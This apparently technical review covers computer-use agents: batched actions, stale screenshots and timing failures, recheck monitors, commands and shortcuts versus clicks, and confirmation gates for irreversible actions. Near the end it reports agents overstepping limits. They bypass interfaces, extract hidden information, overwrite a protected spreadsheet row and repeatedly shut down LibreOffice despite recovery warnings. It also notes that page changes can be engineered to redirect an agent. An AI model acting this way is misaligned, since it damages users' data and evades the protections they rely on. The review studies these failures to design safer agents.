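*OSWorld 2.0* provides a cleaner comparison, because it includes two Claude models in both modes on the same 108 long tasks.

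| Model and mode | Completed | Partial score | Turns | Tool calls | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, batched | 20.6% | 54.8% | 103 | 481.8 | $72.4 |
| Opus 4.8, single | 18.5% | 49.3% | 190.5 | 190.5 | $76.1 |
| Opus 4.7, batched | 18.2% | 48.9% | 160.7 | 597.1 | $33.6 |
| Opus 4.7, single | 13.9% | 49.1% | 318.4 | 318.4 | $35.8 |

With batching, Opus 4.8 took 46% fewer turns and Opus 4.7 took about half as many. (According to the running text, Opus 4.7 took about 190 turns with batching, which would be a 40% reduction.) Completion differed by only about two tasks out of 108 for Opus 4.8 and about five for Opus 4.7. If each pair of results came from independent samples, the standard error of the difference would be about five percentage points, more than either gap. The real uncertainty may be somewhat lower because both modes were tested on the same tasks, but these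 results don't establish that batching improves success. The partial scores are also inconclusive, since Opus 4.8 gained 5.5 points with batching and Opus 4.7 lost 0.2.

At its batched rate of 4.7 calls per turn, Opus 4.8 could have made its original 190.5 calls in about 41 turns. It took 103 because it made many more calls when it could batch, and Opus 4.7 made nearly twice as many as it had without batching. The averages don't show what the extra calls were for. They may include useful checks, but also clicks that the agent would have skipped if each had required a separate turn. Batching halved the turns but increased the number of actions, and each extra action that changes something is another chance of a side effect.

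The extra activity may help explain why batching saved so little money. Cost per task fell by 5% for Opus 4.8 and 6% for Opus 4.7. Output tokens fell by 14% for Opus 4.8 and hardly at all for Opus 4.7.

The effect on running time is harder to judge. The test software pauses for three seconds after each action. If that pause also applies inside a batch, Opus 4.8 spent roughly 24 minutes per task waiting with batching and under 10 minutes without it. A shorter pause would remove much of that waiting but increase the risk that an action arrives before the interface is ready.

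A model that is allowed to batch tool calls doesn't always make large batches. GPT-5.5 used the batched setting throughout but averaged 149.8 tool calls in 95.2 turns, or about 1.6 per turn. Its calls are snippets of code, though, and one snippet can contain several clicks.

### The case for looking after every action

Some designs, such as the safety test SEAM, allow only one action per turn, which gives the agent a chance to notice a mistake before it affects later actions. Mistakes are also easier to diagnose after a single action. If the agent clicks the Amount field and the calendar opens, it knows which click went wrong. After a seven-action batch, it may see only an error page with several possible causes and perhaps no sign of which fields it filled in correctly, so it needs more turns to find out.

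Some controls, such as scroll wheels and sliders, need this kind of feedback because the agent has to see the current value before it decides how far to move next. Alibaba's *Qwen-UI-Agent Technical Report* reviews every failed run of another model, Qwen 3.7 Plus, on physical phones and attributes 9.1% of the failures to such controls. The model kept swiping by a fixed distance and overshooting. Another 18.2% of the failures involved pop-ups, paywalls, CAPTCHAs or blank pages. These failures show how often a real phone departs from what a model expects, though batching did not necessarily cause them.

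However, neither of the controlled comparisons found that batching lowered success. In *UFO²*, the results differed by at most one task in either direction, and in *OSWorld 2.0*, the batched runs completed slightly more tasks. This is reasonable evidence that batching doesn't greatly reduce performance in a test environment, but weaker evidence about safety. A checker that looks only at the final state can miss the effects of a stray click, and test environments tend to have fewer unexpected pop-ups than a real phone.

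How much time batching saves also depends on how long each model call takes. If a call takes ten seconds or more, checking a new screenshot after each of 13 spreadsheet actions adds minutes. If a call takes only a second or two, the same checks add much less time, although each screenshot still adds to the token cost.

A system can use different rules for different actions. For example, it can require a new screenshot before Submit and after any click that opens a window. Abhyankar and colleagues suggest having the planner write conditional actions, such as closing a dialog if one opens, which a smaller grounding model resolves when the new screen appears. This would save a call to the large model while still using the new screen.

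An agent that takes a screenshot after every action may still act on an outdated one, because some interfaces change while the model is choosing the next action.

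## When the screen changes between observation and action

*Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents* (Xu, 2026) timed Claude Opus 4.6 on ten OSWorld tasks and found an average gap of 6.51 seconds between a screenshot and the resulting action, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds. If a notice loads at the top of the expense form during that gap, it can push the Submit button down, so a click on the button's old position lands on something else. The screenshot is then a stale observation, meaning it no longer matches the interface when the action arrives.

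### Four events and four failures

*One Step, Four Clocks* describes the timing of a response with four events:

- E: the environment changes in a way that matters to the task.
- O: an observation becomes available to the agent's controller.
- D: the controller commits to a decision and can no longer change the action.
- A: the application receives the action.

The environment can change at any point in this sequence, so two responses that take equally long can fail for different reasons. In one of the paper's test tasks, the agent has to click a balloon that drifts across the screen. It can fail in four ways:

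- Missed: the balloon appears and leaves between two screenshots, so the agent never sees it.
- Stale: a newer screenshot shows the balloon's current position before the agent commits, but the agent still aims at the old one.
- Invalidated: the position is right when the agent commits, but the balloon moves away before the application receives the click.
- Late: the click arrives after the time limit.

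Each failure needs a different remedy. An agent that misses events has to observe the screen more often, and one that uses stale evidence needs a way to revise a decision already under way. Delivering the click faster helps with invalidated actions, while late actions require a faster response overall. Many agents take no screenshots while the model is working, so they need both more frequent screenshots and a way to use them.

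### Testing with the interface running

The paper's test bed, ChronotopeGym, runs tasks under three conditions. In Paused, the task stands still until the agent acts. In Replay, the agent receives the same changing screenshots at the same times as in a real run, but a response that was right at the start still counts. In Live, the task keeps changing, and the action must be right when the application receives it. A fall in success between Paused and Replay would mean the changing images confuse the agent. A fall between Replay and Live means the task moved on before the action arrived.

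Something different changes in each of the five tasks: a notification disappears, a balloon moves, an authenticator code expires, a banner pushes a button down the page, or a trading signal reverses. The tasks are small and built to isolate timing, and the timing study includes only agents that can already do the Paused version. The results therefore show how much damage a change can do, but not how often such changes occur in ordinary work.

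One agent with separate planning and grounding models succeeded in 96% of trials in Replay and 29% in Live. Another agent, running Qwen3.8-27B, found the disappearing notification in every Paused and Replay trial but failed every Live trial, because it took 5.3 seconds to respond and the notification lasted 4 seconds. Its success rate also fell from 100% to 0% on the balloon and trading tasks, even though its actions met the deadline. In the trading task, the signal reversed after two seconds, so the agent's order was wrong by the time it arrived.

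A further experiment separated the effect of outdated information from that of slow responses. It kept the model call and the time of the click the same, and changed only the screenshot used to choose the click position. The balloon moved at 4, 8 or 16 pixels per second, and at each speed, using the latest screenshot instead of the first raised the success rate from 0% to 100%.

### Keeping, updating or restarting

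An agent that detects a change can also run the model again on a newer screenshot. The paper compared this with keeping the original action and with updating only the click position or the typed code.

| What changes while the model is working | Keep the action | Restart the model | Update the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon drifts at 1 pixel per second | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Balloon drifts at 2 pixels per second | 100 | 0 | 100 |
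| Balloon drifts at 4 pixels per second | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Balloon jumps once, then stays still | 0 | 99 | 100 |
| Authenticator code changes once | 0 | 98 | 100 |
| Banner moves a button once | 0 | not reported | 100 |

*Successful trials out of 100, with Qwen3.8-27B*

Restarting worked well when the interface changed once and then settled. But when the balloon drifted at 2 pixels per second, restarting guaranteed failure on a task that was otherwise certain to succeed, because the balloon kept moving during the seconds added by the second model call. Updating the action instead took about a thousandth of a second.

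The paper's controller, Chronotope, chooses among these responses. It keeps taking screenshots while the model works and compares the proposed action with the latest screenshot before committing. If only the click position or typed text is out of date, Chronotope replaces that detail. If the action no longer makes sense, as when a buy signal becomes a sell signal, Chronotope restarts the model.

Chronotope needs a specific routine for each kind of update, such as finding the balloon or reading the new code, to avoid calling the large model again. The perfect scores depend on those routines working reliably, and a general agent would not have one for every application. With the smaller model UI-TARS-1.5-7B, updating raised success on the balloon task from 0% to 69%.

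### A moving pop-up in a booking task

*OSWorld 2.0* includes a similar problem in a more realistic workflow. The agent has to open the booking page for Le Meurice, a hotel in Paris, and select the Deluxe Suite, but a promotional pop-up that drifts continuously around the screen gets in the way. The screenshot shows the pop-up's Close button, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. The benchmark's case study shows the pop-up in three places as the agent repeatedly tries to close it, and states that "no amount of additional reasoning can compensate" for the delay.

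More reasoning before each click would make the screenshot older by the time the agent clicks. But the task is possible for a screenshot-based agent, since one run with Claude Opus 4.7 got past the pop-up and reached the checkout. One way might be to find a route that doesn't require clicking a moving button.

Six of the benchmark's 108 tasks involve this kind of continuous movement. GPT-5.5 completed half of them, Opus 4.7 a third and Claude Sonnet 4.6 none. These scores are a poor measure of timing skill, partly because the tasks are so few and partly because agents can avoid the timing problem. In a browser game about a running dinosaur, GPT-5.5 reached a passing score by writing a script that read the pixels and pressed the keys. The script could react quickly because it didn't have to call the model before each jump.

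### Watching continuously and preparing responses

To reduce missed events, *Agent-Computer Observation Interfaces Enable Dynamic Computer Use* (Li and Shi, 2026) adds a program that samples the screen about three times a second between the agent's turns. The program discards samples in which little has changed and passes on up to five images per turn. The model also writes a short description of anything new, which stays in its history after the images are gone. In one task, a carousel showed customer reviews one after another, and these descriptions let the agent count how many contained the word "excellent".

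The full system, which also transcribes speech, raised scores on 100 browser tasks by up to 48 percentage points, depending on the model. But the extra images made Gemini 3 Flash perform worse, and Li and Shi found that the added delay could outweigh the benefit in browser games. Chronotope solved 41 to 49 of the same 100 tasks, depending on how much history it kept, so its perfect scores on the small timing tasks don't carry over to broader work.

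Late actions need a different approach. *Why Are GUI Agents Correct but Late?* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a prompt that appears for a fraction of a second and asks for one of three keys. Before the prompt appears, the system has the model prepare a response to each possible prompt. The model then only has to pick the matching case, which typically takes about 325 milliseconds instead of 567 for a full response. If the match is too late or too uncertain, the controller does nothing.

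When the prompt lasted 650 milliseconds, preparation raised success from 21 to 33 out of 42 trials. At 500 milliseconds, the ordinary agent never succeeded and the prepared one succeeded 28 times. Neither pressed a wrong key. A third agent predicted its next steps but still called the model for a full response after the prompt appeared. It never succeeded, so prediction helped only when it removed the slow call. The method needs about 2.4 seconds of preparation and a short list of possible events. On a broader benchmark, Dong and colleagues found that it did no better overall than an ordinary agent, and that the ordinary agent was stronger where the right response could not be listed in advance.

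### When a slow check makes things worse

A check before acting can catch a bad decision, but it also gives the interface more time to change. Suppose a decision is right for its screenshot with probability $p$, and relevant changes occur at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per second. If any such change makes the action wrong, an action that arrives $t$ seconds after the screenshot is still right with probability

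$$p\,e^{-\lambda t}.$$

A check that raises $p$ to $p'$ but takes another $c$ seconds improves the result only if

$$p'e^{-\lambda(t+c)} > p\,e^{-\lambda t}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad \lambda c < \ln\frac{p'}{p}.$$

Xu estimates that having a model recheck the screen would add about five seconds. If this raised the share of correct decisions from 90% to 95%, it would improve overall reliability only if relevant changes came more than about 92 seconds apart on average. An expense form easily meets that condition, but a page with live prices may not. The check could still be worthwhile before a payment, where a wrong action does far more harm than a failed attempt.

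A quick second check after the slow one eases this trade-off. If the second check finds that the interface has changed, the controller can cancel the action. A change goes unnoticed only if it occurs in the short gap between the second check and the action, or if that check can't detect it.

### Rechecking immediately before the action

Software engineers call this problem a time-of-check to time-of-use fault. A program checks something, such as a file's permissions, which then changes before the program acts. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Atomicity for Agents*, tested ten open-source agents on 14 examples from the web, nine on pages they built and five on real websites. In one, the user sets a limit of $600 for a plane ticket, and the price rises from $500 to $700 after the agent has read it. Others involve late-loading advertisements, rotating carousels and expiring login codes.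 Such changes are common on ordinary websites, but someone can also deliberately cause them in order to redirect an agent.

All ten agents failed at least some cases. Three agents that select page elements instead of screen coordinates avoided the errors caused by moving layouts, but they still relied on old prices and expired codes. Warning an agent in its instructions that pages might change made no measurable difference.

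Jiang and colleagues then added a monitor that records changes to the page's elements, text and layout while the model is working. Just before the action, the controller reads this record and, if it contains any changes, cancels the action and alerts the user. Unlike the check between batched actions in UFO², this check looks for changes across the page, even if the next control is still visible and enabled.

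Xu's recheck works on the whole desktop and makes three comparisons:

1. It takes a fresh screenshot and compares a small square around the click target with the same area in the original.
2. It compares the rest of the screen and looks for changes in more than 0.2% of the pixels.
3. It compares the lists of open windows and looks for new ones whose titles suggest a warning or alert.

Any one of these can cancel the action. None of them caught every kind of change on its own.

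| | Page monitor (Jiang and colleagues) | Screen comparison (Xu) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Cases with a wrong action fell from 14 of 14 to none | 180 of 180 visible changes |
| False alarms | No rate reported | 0 in 30 ordinary trials |
| Added delay | Under 0.05 seconds | Under 0.1 seconds |
| Misses | 2 or 3 per 1,000 in a stress test | Nearly all changes that left no visible trace |

The page monitor misses changes that occur in the roughly 0.13 seconds between the recheck and the action. To measure these misses, Jiang and colleagues timed changes to fall within that gap as often as possible, so misses should be rarer when changes happen by chance. They count a cancelled action as a success in their detection result, which doesn't show how many tasks the agent went on to finish. They also acknowledge that harmless updates, such as a refreshed advertisement, can stop the agent unnecessarily.

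The screen comparison raised no false alarms in 30 trials, which is encouraging, but with so few trials the true rate could still be almost 10%. Even a rate of 2% per action would interrupt a 50-action task about once on average. On a standard HD screen, 0.2% of the pixels is roughly a 64-by-64-pixel area, so a playing video could cancel every action. In a separate set of trials, Xu recorded one alarm caused by an unrelated browser animation.

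Of the two methods, only a page monitor can register a change in a page's code that alters no pixels, and only a screen comparison can detect a new window elsewhere on the desktop. Neither can detect a price that has changed on the server but not yet on the page.

After cancelling an action, the agent still has to complete the original task. If a banner has moved the Submit button once, taking a new screenshot and planning again should be enough. But if the pop-up keeps moving, the recheck could cancel every click, which would prevent wrong clicks but leave the pop-up open. The agent would then need to update the click position just before clicking, or use a command or direct link that doesn't depend on the button's position.

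## Commands, APIs and saved routines in place of clicks

A shortcut is a command, API call, direct link or saved routine that replaces a series of interface actions. It can save the agent many turns and avoids the problem of buttons that move.

### Kinds of shortcut

*MAS-Bench* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of phone tasks, gives examples from the Amazon app of actions that replace taps. An API (application programming interface) is a set of functions that a program offers to other software, and one API call opens the shopping cart. A deep link is an address that opens a particular page inside an app, such as the results of a product search. It usually leaves the agent on a visible page, which the agent can read before its next action.

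A shell command or script runs in the operating system. It can change files directly or control a program through the program's own scripting functions.

A saved routine is a stored sequence of actions that the agent runs as one, and it can mix taps with API calls and deep links. If it includes taps, it works only from the right starting screen. Mobile-Agent-E, a phone agent that builds routines from its past tasks, therefore stores preconditions with each routine, as Bai and colleagues describe. A routine that enters an amount on an expense form might require the form to be open and the Amount field to be empty. The agent checks only the stored preconditions, so it would also run this routine on the wrong claim's form if that form were open and empty.

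Shortcuts also differ in how much of the application they bypass. An API call to the expense portal goes through the portal's server, which can still reject a claim above the spending limit. A script that writes directly to the portal's database skips that check. Neither triggers a warning that exists only on the web page, such as a notice that someone has already claimed for the same receipt.

### Renaming 40 files

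Suppose a folder contains Scan 001.pdf to Scan 040.pdf, and the user wants them renamed Receipt 001.pdf to Receipt 040.pdf. In a file manager, the agent can click each file, press F2, type the new name and press Enter, which takes 160 actions in total. If each action succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of completing all of them without an error is 20%.

In a common Linux shell, one command does the same job:

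`for f in Scan*.pdf; do mv "$f" "Receipt ${f: -7}"; done`

The command finds every PDF whose name starts with "Scan" and renames it to "Receipt" plus the last seven characters of the old name (such as "001.pdf"). It takes one turn and involves no grounding.

A mistake in the pattern can affect every file at once. If the folder also contains Scanner warranty.pdf, the command renames it Receipt nty.pdf. Keeping the last five characters instead of the last seven is worse, because Scan 001, 011, 021 and 031 all become Receipt 1.pdf. The `mv` command normally replaces an existing file without a confirmation prompt, so the 40 scans become ten files and 30 receipts are lost.

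An agent that made the same mistake by clicking would probably lose nothing. It would rename the first ten files badly, then try to give the eleventh a name already in use. File managers typically block this or show a warning. The agent would also see the name of the warranty file before renaming it.

The agent can make the command just as safe, but it has to add the safeguards itself. Adding `-n` to `mv` stops it from overwriting existing files. Replacing `mv` with `echo` prints the old and new names without changing anything, so the agent can confirm that the list contains 40 files and 40 different new names. Printing the list and then running the command takes two turns, still far fewer than 160.

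### Ready-made shortcuts on a phone

*MAS-Bench* has 139 tasks in 11 Android apps, including 92 that each use a single app and 47 that use several. It comes with 88 prepared shortcuts: 70 deep links, 11 API calls and 7 scripts for repetitive subtasks. Every task has at least one useful shortcut, but no shortcut completes a whole task, so the agent has to combine them with ordinary taps.

Zhao and colleagues ran several agents with and without the shortcuts. MobileAgentV2 and T3A both used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

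| Agent | Success without | Success with | Steps without | Steps with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileAgentV2 | 35.2% | 63.3% | 19.3 | 12.9 |
| T3A | 45.3% | 55.4% | 15.8 | 12.8 |
| GLM-4.5V | 52.6% | 68.3% | 17.2 | 14.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 25.9% | 42.5% | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 22.8% | 23.7% | 17.5 | 20.4 |
| ScaleCUA-32B | 23.1% | 21.6% | 19.2 | 18.9 |

The first four agents improved on both measures, and their time per task fell by 13% to 30%. MobileAgentV2, which works from screenshots, gained 28 points, while T3A, which reads a structured list of interface elements, gained 10. The gap may arise because shortcuts mainly remove grounding errors, which T3A should make less often, but two agents are too few to confirm this.

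ScaleCUA-32B rarely called a shortcut, so its two-task drop gives a rough idea of how much scores vary for other reasons. The gains of 10 points or more are much larger, but they probably still overstate the benefit for everyday use, where many tasks have no prepared shortcut.

An agent also has to recognise when a shortcut is irrelevant. Zhao and colleagues tested this on 23 tasks that span several apps by replacing the useful shortcuts with unrelated ones. In relative terms, GLM-4.5V's success rate fell by 7.7% and Qwen3-VL-4B's by two-thirds. Qwen3-VL-4B had also made many redundant shortcut calls in the main test, which helps explain why its step count rose.

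### Shortcuts that agents make for themselves

People wrote or collected those 88 shortcuts, and doing the same for every app would be a lot of work. Zhao and colleagues therefore tested shortcuts that agents had generated from their own earlier runs. They gave each collection to the same agent, T3A, on a random half of the tasks.

| Source of the shortcuts | Shortcut calls that worked | Tasks completed | Time per task |
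|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcuts | – | 43% | 189 s |
| Prepared by people | 100% | 52% | 152 s |
| Generated by Mobile-Agent-E | 71% | 49% | 225 s |
| Recordings of subtasks | 73% | 43% | 237 s |
| Routines that locate each target afresh | 75% | 38% | 216 s |
| Recordings of whole tasks | 10% | 34% | 245 s |

All four generated collections of shortcuts made the agent slower than having none. Recordings of whole tasks did worst because they repeat the original actions even when the app's state has changed. The agent called these recordings about three times per task, and nine in ten calls failed. Mobile-Agent-E's routines did increase the number of completed tasks, but only by about four out of 70.

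Testing generated shortcuts before use can make them more reliable. In *Improving Proficiency and Efficiency of Android GUI Agents via Self-Generating Tool Actions*, Lee, Jin and Lee (2026) had a model write Python functions that read and change an app's database, files or settings. One function adds a calendar entry without opening the calendar.

Such functions are awkward to test separately, since a function that deletes an entry needs an entry to delete. A system called DroidTool therefore tests related functions in sequence, creating an entry, reading it back and then deleting it. If a function fails, a model repairs the code and the system tests it again. In this way, 113 of 121 proposed functions passed. When agents later used them, 90.2% of calls ran without an error, compared with 78.8% for functions tested separately and 74.9% for functions tested on a simulated interface.

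On 335 Android tasks, agents with these functions succeeded 79.2% of the time in an average of 6.5 steps, compared with 74.7% and 8.1 steps for agents that used only the screen. Agents that could write their own commands during the task succeeded 77.0% of the time in 7.8 steps. The prepared functions clearly saved steps, but they raised the success rate only 2.2 points above that of improvised commands, a small difference given the variation between runs.

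In the 90.2% figure, a call counts as successful if it produced no error, even if it didn't do what the user wanted. A function that adds an appointment on the wrong day would pass. Inspecting the functions' effects through the interface could catch such a mistake, but Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they did not do this. DroidTool also relies on people to write documents describing where each app keeps its data.

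Preparing a routine takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if the agent uses it often enough. ActionEngine, another system that Bai and colleagues review, compiles frequent interaction patterns into programs. This reduced the cost from $0.71 to $0.06 and halved the delay.

### Giving desktop agents a command line

A desktop agent can write whatever code the task needs instead of choosing from a prepared list. *CoAct-1* (2025) describes a system in which an Orchestrator divides up the task and assigns each subtask to either a Programmer, which writes and runs code, or a GUI Operator, which clicks and types. The Programmer can run some code, read the output and write more, so a single coding subtask may involve several model calls. A step count must include those calls to reflect the time spent.

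Adding commands to an existing agent doesn't necessarily make it faster. *CUA-Universe* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) ran models on the same 244 OSWorld tasks with the interface alone and with an added command tool. It left out tasks on the operating system itself and tasks that span several applications. The table calls each step a "turn" because a step here is one decision by the model.

| Model | Success, GUI | Success, GUI and commands | Turns, GUI | Turns, GUI and commands | Reported step gain |
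|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 68.0% | 14.7 | 19.0 | 1.55 |
| Seed2.1 Pro | 55.7% | 59.0% | 28.4 | 27.7 | 1.10 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 53.7% | 54.5% | 27.2 | 28.9 | 1.15 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 21.7% | 24.6% | 58.6 | 54.1 | 2.63 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained to use commands | 23.4% | 40.2% | 39.6 | 28.6 | 2.35 |

The table omits a sixth model, EvoCUA-8B, because its reported success rate with commands is 43.3%, but its results for individual applications add up to about 34%. The trained model has a smaller discrepancy, with results by application that add up to about 38% rather than the reported 40.2%.

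GPT-5.5's average number of turns rose by 29% with commands, although its reported step gain of 1.55 suggests that they saved about a third of its turns. One reason is that the step gain covers only tasks that the model solved both ways, whereas the average also includes failures. The other is that Shi and colleagues calculated a ratio for each task and then averaged the ratios, which exaggerates savings. If commands cut one task from 10 turns to 2 and lengthened another from 2 to 10, the ratios would be 5 and 0.2, which average 2.6, although the total would be 12 turns either way.

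The four untrained models in the table completed only two to eight more tasks with commands. That small gain may not come entirely from the commands, because the agent also received the location of the input file in the command version.

Training made a much larger difference. Shi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B on 4,923 successful runs that mixed clicks and commands. Its success rate hardly changed with the interface alone, but rose from 24.6% to 40.2% with commands available. Much of this improvement seems to depend on practice with the tested applications. On Chrome tasks, success rose from 23.9% to 37.0% when the training included Chrome and the other OSWorld applications, but only to 26.1% when it covered eight other programs.

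In a separate test on 320 tasks, Kimi K2.5 also did better when it received hints about which operations suited commands and which suited the screen. The same commands were available in every run. With the hints, the share of runs that a judging model rated highly enough to keep rose from 44% to 51%, and the average length fell from 26.7 to 22.8 turns.

### The same tasks by clicks or by commands

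*GUI vs. CLI* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by limiting each agent to one of the two interfaces. Both kinds of agent were given the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same starting states and final checks. One kind could use only the screen, mouse and keyboard. The other worked from a command line (CLI) and could make changes only through CLI-Anything, a collection of ready-made commands for each application. It could not edit files directly or write its own programs to do the work, so the study mainly tested a collection of shortcuts.

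| Model | Success, clicks | Success, commands | Time, clicks | Time, commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% | 456 s | 254 s |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% | 346 s | 249 s |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% | 245 s | 209 s |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% | not tested | 188 s |

The best agent using clicks scored 59.1% and the best using commands scored 48.2%, but the two agents used different models. With the same model, clicking succeeded about twice as often or more, while commands were faster.

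The commands often failed because the collection was incomplete. Zhou and colleagues found that it could satisfy only 37.6% of the checks that decide whether a task is complete. In Audacity, for example, agents could add chapter labels through the menus, but the commands did not reliably save them in the project. Commands did better than clicking on a four-page diagram in draw.io because they could create pages, shapes and connections directly. The clicking agents ran out of steps with much of the diagram missing.

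Zhou and colleagues then repaired the collection, using the checks to find what was missing. GPT-5.5's success rose from 48.2% to 69.3%, and its average time fell to 163 seconds. They present this as an upper bound, since a developer would not normally know beforehand what the tests require. The improvement is good evidence that missing commands caused many of the failures, but it doesn't show that commands beat clicks, because GPT-5.5 never attempted the tasks by clicking. Although the repaired commands could satisfy every check, the agent still failed about three tasks in ten, and its success on spreadsheets and documents fell slightly.

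Some failures occurred because the agent had to supply information that an interface normally fills in. When a person adds an object through a menu, the program may give it a default name and identifier. An agent using commands sometimes chose the wrong ones, so an object that looked correct failed the final check.

Clicking agents failed in other ways. Of 80 failed runs by GPT-5.4, 61% failed mainly at carrying out the procedure and 39% at finding the right control. Giving the agent step-by-step instructions on 176 tasks cut the average time from 397 to 315 seconds but raised success only from 59.7% to 60.2%, a difference of one task. Lee and colleagues also found no benefit from written guides on Android. A shortcut can still help, because it performs the steps for the agent.

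### What an agent misses by going around the interface

Shortcuts are most justified when a task is repetitive and its result is easy to define. A command can specify a file exactly, which avoids the risk of clicking the wrong one. Developers can also test a command in advance and reuse it, and the agent can often preview its effect. If the command is wrong, correcting its code once fixes it for every later use.

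An interface can show which document is open, reject an invalid date or warn that a file will be overwritten. An agent that bypasses the interface has to get that information another way or act without it. If a command edits a file that is open in another program, that program's window may also still show the old version, and saving from it could overwrite the command's changes. Shi and colleagues added software to refresh the window after such edits.

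*OSWorld 2.0* gives some evidence of these risks. Across its 108 long tasks, GPT-5.5 spent 78% of its effort on code, APIs and file operations, while Claude Opus 4.7 spent about 37% on these and 37% on the interface. GPT-5.5 used about a quarter as many output tokens as Opus 4.7, and fewer of its runs scored zero (19% compared with 31%). However, Yuan and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 often edited an application's underlying data in ways that produced the wrong result.

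In one task, the agent had to add approved purchases to a spreadsheet. GPT-5.5 edited the file's underlying code and overwrote a protected row. A spreadsheet program can block changes to locked cells, but that protection doesn't apply to a script that rewrites the file directly. Opus 4.7 worked closer to the visible interface, which kept the spreadsheet's structure intact, but it still missed one of the approvals.

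Yuan and colleagues also examined all 216 runs by these two models for unsafe behaviour. In about a third of tasks, an agent bypassed the visible interface, and in about 14% it extracted information hidden by the application. In one run, an agent repeatedly shut down LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. Opus 4.7 used code less than GPT-5.5 overall but bypassed the interface more often, mainly by changing system settings. The amount of code an agent uses is therefore a poor guide to how much risk it takes.

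These findings come from one run per model on each task, and the models differ in much more than their use of code. The findings show that the behaviour occurs, but not that working through code caused the failures. A better test would run the same model several times with and without commands and check for side effects as well as the requested result. *CUA-Universe* compares runs with and without commands, but its OSWorld scores come from the benchmark's standard final check, which can miss damage elsewhere.

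For now, the risk of a shortcut is easier to judge by what it changes than by whether it is a command or a click. A deep link that opens a page usually changes nothing, and a script that only reads files can't overwrite them. Before running a command that renames 40 files, the agent should preview the changes and back up the files. If the command then loses 30 receipts, the agent can restore them and try again.

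## Irreversible actions and when to ask the user

An agent may need to ask the user before taking an action that can't be undone. For example, 30 lost receipts can be restored from a backup, but an email sent to the wrong client can't be recalled. Each question takes the user's time and attention, so the agent needs a way to decide which actions to ask about.

### One click, many possible effects

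Clicks are hard to classify because their effects depend on the program. Clicking Submit, for example, can have different effects on different expense portals. Tool calls are easier to classify because a name such as `send_email` indicates the effect. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) sorts tool calls into five classes, R0 to R4, according to the means of recovery that the system's developers declare for each. By default, a gate asks the user about any call in classes R2 to R4. A call's class still depends on the setting. For example, a call placed in R1 because the system saves the old state first belongs there only if the system keeps that copy.

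*Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) divides on-screen actions into three classes. Ordinary gestures can completely undo a reversible action, such as ticking a box on an unsubmitted form. A compensatable action has a lasting outside effect that a second action can offset, as when a cancellation notice follows a mistaken announcement. The third class is irreversible actions, such as completing a payment.

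Compensatable actions are easy to underestimate. Deleting a sent message may remove the sender's copy but leave the recipient's, and a refund returns the money but not the last hotel room. *Can You Undo It?* also warns that people can suffer serious harm before any compensation arrives, so its classes don't replace a judgement of how severe an action is. Some irreversible actions, such as sending a thank-you note, rarely do any harm.

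*The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (2026) calls it "irreversibility blindness" when an agent treats "Confirm Delete" the same way as "Next". A confirmation dialog is a useful cue that the next click is hard to reverse, but it offers no protection if the agent clicks through it like any other button.

*GUI-Reflection* (2025) includes a test of whether a model knows how to undo an action. The model sees the screen before and after the action, then picks the one operation out of six that best restores the first screen. This is a sensible test of navigation, but the application's state can differ even when two screens look identical. For example, after an agent submits an expense claim, pressing Back may show the form again even though the finance department still has the claim.

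### When a check is worth its cost

Suppose an action is wrong with probability $p$, and a wrong action causes a loss $L$. Without a check, the expected loss is $pL$. A check costs $c$ each time and catches a share $d$ of the errors, which leaves an expected loss of $p(1-d)L$. It also stops a share $f$ of the correct actions, and each of these false alarms costs $r$. The total expected cost with the check is

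$$c + p(1-d)L + (1-p)fr.$$

The check is worthwhile if this total is less than $pL$, which simplifies to

$$p\,d\,L > c + (1-p)\,f\,r.$$

For example, suppose every cost is measured in turns, with $p = 0.02$, $d = 0.8$, $c = 1$, $f = 0.05$ and $r = 10$. The right side is then 1.49. If a mistake would cost 500 turns, which is well over an hour at ten seconds per turn, the left side is 8 and the check is clearly worthwhile. If a mistake would cost only 4 turns, as when a wrong amount has to be retyped, the left side is 0.064 and the check is not worthwhile. The break-even loss is about 93 turns.

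The inequality also shows how sure the agent should be before it skips a check. If an error would lose 500 turns and the other values are unchanged, a check is worthwhile once the chance of error exceeds about 0.4%. If an error would lose only 4 turns, the chance has to exceed about 40%, so no single confidence threshold suits both actions.

This calculation depends on $p$ and $L$, which are hardest to estimate where they matter most. If the true error rate in the example were 0.2% instead of 2%, the left side for a 500-turn loss would fall to 0.8 and the check would no longer be worthwhile. Researchers have good reasons not to measure error rates on the riskiest actions. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) introduces GraceBench, a phone benchmark that avoids payments, orders and account changes and treats them as boundaries that the agent does not cross. The available error rates therefore come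 mostly from actions where mistakes do little harm. Losses also vary widely. Most misdirected emails lead to an apology and a few lead to a lost contract, so an average over a small sample will usually miss the largest losses. A designer can still rank actions by the rough size of the possible loss, which is often enough to separate a payment from a scroll.

The formula also leaves out delay. A user may take minutes to approve an action, so the system needs to recheck the screen quickly after approval, using a check like those tested by Jiang and colleagues and by Xu.

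### ActionGuard in Magentic-UI

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a research prototype from Microsoft that combines web browsing, code and file handling. Before each action, a component called ActionGuard looks up a label the developer gave to that type of action.

| Developer's label | Example | What ActionGuard does |
|---|---|---|
| Never irreversible | Scrolling a page | Lets the action run |
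| Maybe irreversible | Clicking a button | Has a model decide whether to ask |
| Always irreversible | Uploading a file | Asks the user to approve or reject |

The fixed labels avoid an extra model call for scrolling and uploading, but clicks, which are among the most common actions, still need one.

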